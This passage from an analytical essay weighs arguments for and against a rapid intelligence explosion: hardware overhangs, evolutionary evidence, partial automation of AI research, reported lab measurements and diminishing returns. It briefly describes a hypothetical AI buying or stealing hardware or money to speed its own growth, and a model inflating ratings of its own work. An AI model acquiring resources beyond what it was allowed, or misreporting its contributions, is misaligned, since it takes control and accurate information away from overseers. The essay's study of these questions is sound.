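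An AI may also gain less from reading than Bostrom supposes. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on how people become experts. People try something, see what happens, and gradually learn to recognise situations and what to do in them. Practice without good feedback does not work, and in some professions experienced people do little better than beginners. Sotala reproduces a list from the psychologist James Shanteau, who put weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. If machines learn in the same way, a system that had read every paper on machine learning would still have to run experiments to become a good researcher.

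Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument that self-improvement runs into a shortage of data. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and lists four ways to predict better:

- A system can calculate more accurately how evidence should change its beliefs, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
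- It can start from better assumptions, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose them before it has seen any data.
- It can get better data, with no upper bound, but only by interacting with the world.

He concludes that a system can't improve very far by rewriting itself, and that fast progress would depend on getting hardware and data from outside. Existing text is a partial exception, since people have already collected it. But once a system has learned what it can from that text, it has to find new data.

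Benthall's argument supports a much weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Difficulty does become infinite as a calculation approaches perfection, but this is evidence about difficulty at the human level only if humans are close to perfect. Sotala makes the same point about limits on prediction in general. Benthall's claim about starting assumptions applies to an isolated system, whereas a laboratory can try many model designs and keep the ones that learn best. He is also wrong that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom expects it for better diet, genetic enhancement and the internet. Benthall's point about data still stands, and it makes it less plausible that reading alone would improve a system much.

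### Chips that could be bought at once

The other overhang is hardware. If the first human-level AI ran on a modest number of computers, its owners could make it far more capable by buying more computers, which might increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude. This would take hardly any research. Bostrom adds that chips will keep improving, and that a surge in demand from AI could lead manufacturers to make many more of them.

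Yudkowsky's fast scenario also depends on chips that already exist. In it, an AI buys or steals access to vastly more hardware, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a factory. He also suspects that the AI would not need very much hardware. Most people are not scientists, scientists duplicate one another's work, and human brains did not evolve to do science, so he thinks a moderately well-funded project could perhaps buy as much effective computing power as all of humanity applies to the relevant problems.

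Grace again answers that if hardware is cheap and useful, she would expect the project to be using a lot of it already. She adds that the general improvement in chips benefits every software project, not just AI. One commenter suggests that a human-level AI could earn or steal money that its makers never had, but concedes that this would matter for nine people in a basement and not for a project with a government's budget.

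The leading developers resemble the second kind of project. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, when people still did most of its research. A developer of that size can't buy a thousand times as much computing in a week, because it would cost $5 trillion and there aren't that many chips for sale.

This weakens Bostrom's argument but does not refute Yudkowsky's estimate, which assumes software about as efficient as the human brain. Developers who had the chips and still needed human researchers may have lacked such software. Heavy spending leaves less room to buy more chips, but it also increases the number already in place, which could all run much better algorithms if someone suddenly found them.

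### Copies on the first day

These chips are the most important remaining overhang. Once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each additional human researcher takes 20 years or more to educate.

A rough calculation shows how many that could be. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) in its training text. Running the finished model takes about two. The same chips can therefore process three times as many tokens a day running the model as training it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens, or 500 billion a day. If each AI researcher processes 10 million tokens a day reading, writing code and reasoning, the chips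 could run 50,000 of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each AI researcher needed ten times as many tokens, the same chips could run only 5,000 copies, and chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computing budget, so a large developer could move many more chips over from other work.

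A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* gives what seems to be the best general version of the overhang argument. An AI does not have to reach the human level in everything at once. If it already has enormous knowledge, speed and computing power, and good judgement comes last, then it will be well beyond any human when its judgement reaches the human level. Grace's objection does not apply to this version, which works even if every resource is already in use. The argument also fits language models, which knew far more facts than any person while still making mistakes that a careful student would not.

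However, copies increase effort without changing recalcitrance. If the 50,000 copies joined a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers of the same ability, effort would rise about fiftyfold. In the Jones model with λ at 0.5, research would go about seven times as fast, assuming experiments kept up. The increase also happens only once, because when every chip is running an AI researcher, further copies require better software or new chips.

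Grace's reply also applies to part of this overhang. Earlier systems will probably do some of a researcher's job before any AI can do all of it, and a sensible developer will move chips to those systems as soon as it is worth doing. That would spread some of the jump over the preceding months or years. The overhang would be largest if AI systems stayed nearly useless for research until they gained the last missing skill.

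### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky makes another argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that does not depend on anything special happening at the human level. Natural selection raised the intelligence of one family of animals to the human level. If each step had been much harder than the last, he argues, the record of human evolution would look different.

Yudkowsky first notes that human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and that it took roughly five million years to get from early hominids to modern humans. The increase in ability did not need a brain a hundred times as large, which is evidence against any theory in which equal gains in intelligence always take exponentially more hardware. Successive gains did not take longer and longer either. *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like hominid, appeared about 3.2 million years before *Homo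 erectus*, and *Homo sapiens* appeared another 1.8 million years later. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", since it depends on a judgment that the two intervals contain similar amounts of progress.

Yudkowsky next infers from the growth of hominid brains that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If more thinking were of little use, or if extra neurons hardly improved it, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists describe a similar effect in lighting, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total because each unit of electricity produces more light.

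The third step comes from population genetics. If a new mutation increases its carrier's reproductive success by a small fraction s, then in a population of N

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. If the advantage is 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if improvements to the brain had quickly become less valuable, they would have almost stopped evolving, but they continued to evolve until there were humans.

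Yudkowsky also asks why only one species has language and technology. If progress had become steeply harder, the leading species would have slowed and others would have nearly caught up, just as millions of species have poison and none has far better poison than all the rest. Chimpanzees would then have had something like a simple language by the time hominids had full grammar.

Yudkowsky argues from this that the path to greater intelligence should be no steeper for engineers than for evolution, although evolution has a long head start. Engineers can plan, whereas evolution has to reach every design through small changes that each help immediately. This is why freely rotating wheels are extremely rare in living things and common in machines. He knows of no reason why the path should suddenly become steep just above the human level. If a mind starts to do the work that natural selection used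 to do, the effort it can apply grows as it becomes more intelligent. He argues that such a mind will either be too weak to make significant improvements without outside help or improve faster and faster.

### How much the fossils can show

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger towards the end of human evolution, because competition between hominids probably depended more and more on brains. Equal periods of time could then contain very unequal amounts of selection. Yudkowsky agrees that this probably happened, but thinks it can explain only so much. A mutation that only helps in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so complex new machinery has to evolve one step at a time, however strong the selection. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, and the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee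 brain with some adjustments.

He concedes more about sexual selection. If hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence could bring a large reproductive advantage. The genetic equations constrain only reproductive success, so gains in intelligence could have kept shrinking while their reward stayed high. An AI trying to improve itself gets no such reward for being slightly cleverer than its rivals.

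A deeper problem with the argument is that whether difficulty rises or falls depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as it does with chess ratings. Yudkowsky judges from throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes that progress looks steady or slightly accelerating, but none of these measures intelligence. He accepts that we can learn very little about quantities from the brain sizes.

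The evolutionary record is still some evidence against the most pessimistic view, on which every small gain in intelligence takes many times as much effort as the last, because a slow process without foresight kept making improvements all the way to humans. But it does not give an estimate of r, since evolution could have gone as it did with r somewhat above or below 1. It also does not show that difficulty drops at the human level. If the argument from evolution is right, it supports the weaker assumption that difficulty does not suddenly rise there, which Bostrom says is all he needs as long as effort grows enough.

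### Christiano's reply and the role of culture

People often draw a bolder conclusion from the same history. A few million years of small biological changes separate an animal that uses sticks to catch termites from one that has been to the Moon, so perhaps a small change to an AI could also produce an enormous leap. By the time people were making this version of the argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the leading advocate of gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be emulated brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced.

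Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replies that evolution was not optimizing for technology. Selection among chimpanzees mostly favours other traits, so some simple changes that would make them much better at science or at passing on knowledge could have gone unused. Evolution can't favour a trait because it will be valuable to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even if teaching greatly benefits the group. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

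A phone maker that had ignored cameras for ten years would make similarly fast progress once it started on them, because all the easy improvements would still be available. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and make easy improvements as they find them. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow more smoothly in AI than it did in our ancestors. This is close to Grace's reply to the overhangs, since both depend on the idea that easy gains accumulate only where nobody has been looking for them.

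Ngo finds the reply plausible but "far from fully convincing". The reply holds only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which he thinks is about 50 percent likely, and if AI researchers keep finding and making all changes of that kind, which he puts at 30 percent. He says both numbers are very rough.

On the first question, he considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture:

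- Advanced cultural skills may be of little use without near-human intelligence and social ability (40 percent likely to be the most important reason).
- They may have been useful, but evolution did not select for them directly (45 percent).
- They may have been too complex to evolve without those other abilities (15 percent).

Christiano's reply works only if the reason is a lack of direct selection. If culture is useless below a threshold, a system could improve smoothly in every underlying skill and still gain suddenly in what it can do. Ngo cites work on how accurately animals copy one another. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts about 10 rounds of copying on average, and at 95 percent it lasts about 20, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long knowledge survives. The same could happen with AI no matter how hard its developers were trying.

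A comment on the post objects to the first question because humans did evolve, so simple changes to an ape very probably were enough. On this view, what matters is whether AI researchers would miss such changes. Ngo thinks they might, because they do not design a neural network's abilities one by one. They choose a measurable task, and training adjusts the network until it does well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict text, and its makers hoped that other skills would follow. If the task differs from what the developers really want, valuable abilities can go unselected for years, as they did in evolution. This possibility weakens Christiano's contrast between blind evolution and purposeful engineers. It matters less when developers train and test models directly on programming and research, because they would then soon notice most easy gains in those skills.

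The evolutionary argument has another weakness, because much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is not in their brains. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on the theory that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, compares evolution to a training process with two levels. On the outer level, genes change by one small step each generation. On the inner level, each animal starts from almost nothing and learns through billions of small adjustments in its brain, and nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Human ability shot up when people became able to build on what earlier humans had learned, which stopped this loss. Pope argues that any process with these two levels would jump in ability once learning could accumulate this way. AI training does not have these two levels, since developers adjust a network directly and do not erase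 everything it has learned after each small change to the design.

If this is right, the Moon landing shows what happens when a large population starts to accumulate knowledge, but little about how much a slightly better brain can do. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013. He accepted that the start of communication could be a one-time gain, but suggested that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for it. People share what they know slowly and badly, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. He also gave a counterargument, that going from no sharing to a little may be worth far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The printing press is some evidence against this counterargument, because it came long after speech and writing, and the gains that followed seem to have been even larger.

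Language models have already inherited human culture through their training text, so an AI that does research would not get that gain a second time. But what a model works out during a task is usually lost when the task ends, unless someone saves it in notes or uses it to train a later model. If thousands of copies could keep what each learned and pass it on to all the others, this would be the closest thing in AI to the beginning of culture, and progress might well jump. Developers already have good reason to look for a way to do this, and it could arrive before or after AI reaches the human level.

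## How much of AI research AI must do

The calculation that one developer's chips could run 50,000 AI researchers assumed that each could do a researcher's whole job. Suppose instead that they can write code and run experiments but can't tell which experiments are worth running. The developer's 1,000 human researchers then have to decide what 50,000 AI systems should do next, and many of the systems will sit idle. Research still goes faster than before, but its pace now depends on how quickly people make decisions, so making the AI better at everything else hardly speeds it up.

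Bostrom's equation leaves this problem out because it adds the system's effort to everyone else's, so enough AI effort can make up for any shortage of human effort. That assumption is right if AI can replace researchers at every task. If some tasks still need a person, every project needs both kinds of work, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

AI that can replace researchers may also not do so in practice. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as human researchers do, at the same cost. They point out that people might keep their research jobs even then, because companies adopt new technology slowly or because of regulation.

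### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 working hours and AI makes 80 of them instant. The other 20 hours remain, so the project can go at most 5 times as fast. If AI makes 95 hours instant, the limit is 20 times, and with 99 hours it is 100 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

AI work also takes time. If AI does a share p of the work, counted in the hours people used to spend on it, and does it s times as fast as they did, then

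speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

In the row for 95 percent, making the AI ten times faster again raises the speed-up only from 6.9 to 16.8. At that point, the 5 percent of the work that people do takes up 84 percent of the project's time.

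The formula assumes that people who no longer have to write code can do the work that remains. If a laboratory automates its engineers' jobs but its few research leaders were already busy, the pace may hardly change. The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because a laboratory can reorganise its work to need less of what only people can do. If a senior researcher takes a week to choose the best of ten ideas and AI can test all ten in a day, the laboratory can test them all instead. This replaces human judgement with experiment compute, so it works only while the laboratory has spare chips.

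The same arithmetic explains why most tools that help their makers do not set off an explosion. In Grace's example, Google's staff spend only half a percent of their working hours searching, so even instant searches would save them no more than that. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace imagines Google reaching crossover by also coordinating its employees' meals, organising their thoughts and driving their cars. If Google improved all of these services by 10 percent at once, its employees might become nearly 10 percent more productive.

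The strength of the feedback at any moment depends on how much of a project's time the AI's work still takes up. Making the AI 1 percent faster shortens the project by almost 1 percent if the AI's work takes up 95 percent of the time, but by only about 0.16 percent if it takes up 16 percent.

Suppose that r in the growth model is 1.2, so that full automation would bring self-sustaining acceleration, and that each gain in software efficiency speeds up the AI's part of the work by the same percentage. Growth then accelerates only while the AI's work takes up more than 1/r, or 83 percent, of a project's time. An AI that does 80 percent of the work never reaches that threshold. If it does 95 percent, acceleration ends once the AI is about 3.8 times as fast as the people it replaced. If it does 99 percent, acceleration ends once it is about 20 times as fast. After that, research is still faster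 than before automation, but growth slows unless AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

The writer Kevin Kelly has a broader objection of this kind, which Grace also mentions. He thinks faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes will soon hold it back. The table suggests that this depends on how much of the work is slow. If a slow process makes up 1 percent of the work, there is still room for a large speed-up, of up to a hundredfold.

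### Crossover as a stretch of time

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. He expects systems that speed up AI research slightly to come first, then ones that speed it up significantly, and then ones that speed it up radically. If he is right, the feedback would begin gradually, and crossover would be a stretch of time rather than a single day, as Bostrom allows in his note. Developers would already be using weaker AI researchers when the first complete one arrived, so the field would already be moving quickly.

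A simple model by Grace also suggests that the approach to an explosion is more gradual when a project depends on outside help. She compares two projects that start at a tenth the size of the rest of the world and initially grow at the same rate. One supplies all of its own inputs, while the other at first gets most of its inputs from the rest of the world. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly. The other reaches crossover only when it has grown as large as the rest of the world.

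AI could still speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. In a review of the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking this possibility.

However, even if AI takes over research work at a steady rate, most of the acceleration may come at the very end, because the remaining human tasks hold research back until then. If AI took over another 10 percent of the work every year and did it instantly, research after five years could go at most twice as fast as at the start. The limit would be 5 times the starting speed after eight years and 10 times after nine, and it would disappear during the tenth year.

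This reply to Christiano is persuasive, but it treats each task as either human or automated, when AI can also help with tasks it can't take over. If people still do 10 percent of the work and AI advice lets them do it twice as fast, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20 times before AI can do that work itself. That would spread out some of the final jump. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, in which case the final stage would take much longer than the year given in the example. The crossover would most plausibly be long, with a large part of the acceleration near its end, and its timing would depend on which tasks people keep.

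### Carrying out the work

AI research divides roughly into carrying out experiments and choosing them. Most of the evidence that AI can do research concerns the first.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

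These figures are weak evidence of how much faster research goes, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes 30 percent of a researcher's week and AI makes 80 percent of that instant, the researcher saves 24 percent of the week and works about 1.3 times as fast. Writing more code also creates more work elsewhere, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

That bottleneck may not last, because Claude now reviews every proposed change too. Anthropic ran this review on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, which its engineers had missed.

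Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

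This is superhuman performance at a narrow task. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not carry over to real training runs. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it doesn't require deciding what is worth doing.

Claude had more freedom in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Teams of AI agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps using tools, tried to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

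The agents went well beyond following instructions, proposing hypotheses and designing every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. The agents also had about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked ordinary weeks. The agents could try many ideas and quickly find out which ones raised the score, a great advantage when the score is reliable.

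OpenAI also separates doing research from directing it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

### Choosing what to work on

Research judgement includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea. Anthropic tried to measure a small part of it. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed several Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next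 step was better than the researcher's.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often Claude makes better research decisions than people in general. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

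Together, the two results roughly indicate how far Claude is from replacing its users. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, Claude's choice would be better than the user's about 24 percent of the time. It would be better half the time only if more than two-thirds of decisions were detours. These numbers are only illustrations, because real sessions contain many ordinary decisions that fit neither group. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. But it measures only choices of the next step within a project, and choosing the project is a larger decision.

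*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that models often fail altogether at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. A brilliant researcher may spend months refining an idea, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. The essay suggests that such a researcher could now have many automated juniors test variations of the idea. It considers dividing computing power between research directions much harder to automate than coding, because that involves office politics and strategic trade-offs.

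Office politics may be a weaker obstacle than it looks, because managers could let an AI allocate computing power as soon as they trusted it to, and a company that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to try. A lack of good hypotheses is a more serious obstacle, because changing how a company is managed cannot supply them.

Judgement could lag behind because it is hard to check automatically. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and argue that every method of self-improvement relies on some signal in place of human judgement. Training a model on its own work goes well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and badly where it can't. They put the choice of research directions at the hardest-to-check end of this range. Finding out whether a line of research was worth starting may take a year, while testing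 a piece of code can take seconds.

Nearly all the work in the survey has an automatic signal and a person who audits the outcome. The survey can't cover unpublished work at the leading developers, which could be further along.

Anthropic answers that judgement may matter less than people think, because ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at. Choosing research directions might then be less than a tenth of the work. Anthropic concludes that there would be "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never developed good research judgement.

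The argument supports a large speed-up much better than it supports compounding. If choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and only people can do it, research can become up to 20 times as fast. But that limit stays the same however good Claude gets at the rest, unless people learn to choose faster. Anthropic reports that its employees already have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. This makes good choices more valuable and could make choosing take up a larger share of people's time.

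Anthropic's other reading is that judgement will turn out to be an ordinary skill that models acquire in time, as they have already learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The improvement on the 129 detours fits this reading, but that test is the only measure here that isolates judgement, and a model graded the answers.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to put all of this on one scale in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index of research automation uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the levels that matter most:

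- At level 3, AI "collaborates". It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without any human involvement.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

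The index covers both choosing experiments and carrying them out, but level 4 mostly measures carrying them out, because someone who gives an AI a general instruction has already decided that the task is worth doing. The rise since February shows that people now give AI larger pieces of work, but it doesn't mean that we are a quarter of the way to an AI that directs its own development.

The method also has weaknesses. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model that rates its own contribution too generously could inflate every figure. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but the raters,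 and therefore the bias, may change as Anthropic releases new models.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Many of these agents do small parts of tasks that people chose, so the growth model can't use the number of agents as its measure of research effort. Counting each agent as a human researcher would imply that the company had multiplied its research staff many times over.

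### How much faster people say they work

Surveys of researchers measure how much more work each person gets done, which is closer to the quantity the growth model uses. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

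METR's May 2026 survey produced estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR has also found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR gave little weight to an earlier staff survey because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Researchers may overestimate how much time AI saves them if they remember when it finished two days of work in an afternoon but forget the morning they spent correcting it. They may also count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But no one would have spent four years on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic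 four years of work.

The newest figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic employees using the company's best unreleased model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the answers came from informal Slack polls and that METR considered them very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the company.

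METR's estimate for the whole company is much lower. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. The polls used a different baseline, since employees compared their work with what they would do without AI. But both could be roughly right under the formula for partial automation. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

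The work that Claude leads also can't account for all of the acceleration. If the index's 26 percent were a share of the original working time, doing that work instantly would speed up research by only 1.35 times. Most of the gain would then have to come from people working faster with AI help, which is also what Anthropic's researchers told METR. AI assistance has therefore sped up research more than the strictest version of the automation premise suggests, well before AI could do the whole job.

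Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

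Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI raises their productivity to estimate whether the feedback could sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The reports suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 15 percent gain per point would make research about 4 times as productive, while a 9 percent gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

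The comparison suggests that AI was not yet doing enough of the work, though Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is even further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues published the calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and already saw evidence that the return was rising. A return of 9 percent would need to rise by two-thirds to reach the threshold, and AI could raise it most directly by taking over the tasks that now hold researchers back.

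## Whether diminishing returns outpace the growth of AI labour

Even if AI takes over every task in AI research, including choosing what to work on, research will slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

### Fishing in a pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily. The rest are deeper and shrewder, so the time between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks.

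His most extreme example is medicine. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. In farming, developed countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth as before.

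The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), argues that steady growth has needed ever more research. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies put about eighteen times as much research into them.

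Thorstad builds a general argument on this record. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. But an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks a claim this unusual deserves very little credence without many excellent reasons for it. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

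He sees no reason why improving AI should be an exception, since even chips have become much harder to improve. Having AI do the research would not avoid the problem, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slow fall in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

The argument that ideas get harder to find mostly holds when AI does the research. In Bostrom's terms, replacing people with machines changes the optimization power applied to research but not its recalcitrance, or how hard progress is to make. Thorstad allows one small exception. Part of the measured decline in research productivity occurs because researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and AI systems are very good at holding large amounts of knowledge. The record of human research therefore probably overstates how quickly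 ideas would get harder for AI to find, but nobody knows by how much.

His argument is also more relevant to how long an explosion could last than to whether one could start. He accepts that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

The weak step is the one about compounding, because the AI workforce compounds too.

### When a growing workforce keeps up

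In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show when diminishing returns outpace the growth of AI labour. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes even less, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

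Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if r is below 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

By this standard, the decline in chip research productivity was mild. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last, which gives an r of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and, for 2006 to 2022, about 5 for the type of chip used in AI, but thinks they may be somewhat too high.

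If each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last, the thirtieth would take about 50 times as much as the first. But a workforce that doubled each time would by then be over 500 million times as large. By contrast, the chip industry's research effort took about ten years to double, because it depended on people and money rather than on the chips themselves.

Thorstad's best-known evidence therefore shows that research productivity falls, but not that it falls fast enough to stop an explosion. Economy-wide evidence is more favourable to him. Forethought notes that research effort has grown faster than output per person, which implies an r below 1. Since r differs so much between fields, we need estimates for AI software.

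### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, by comparing two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The rates are logarithmic, so a threefold yearly gain counts as ln 3, or about 1.1. If software efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6. If effort also triples, r is 1. The formula is exact only when software improves at a steady rate. If progress is speeding up, recent effort has not yet had its full effect on software, so the formula underestimates r.

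Research effort includes people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They reason that a sensible developer moves money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar would help equally on either, so the shares measure how much each input matters. Suppose salaries are a third of spending, staff numbers double every year and computing power grows 3.3 times. Research effort then grows about 2.8 times a year, and if software efficiency triples each year, r is just under 1.1. In their own rough calibration, software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is exactly 1.

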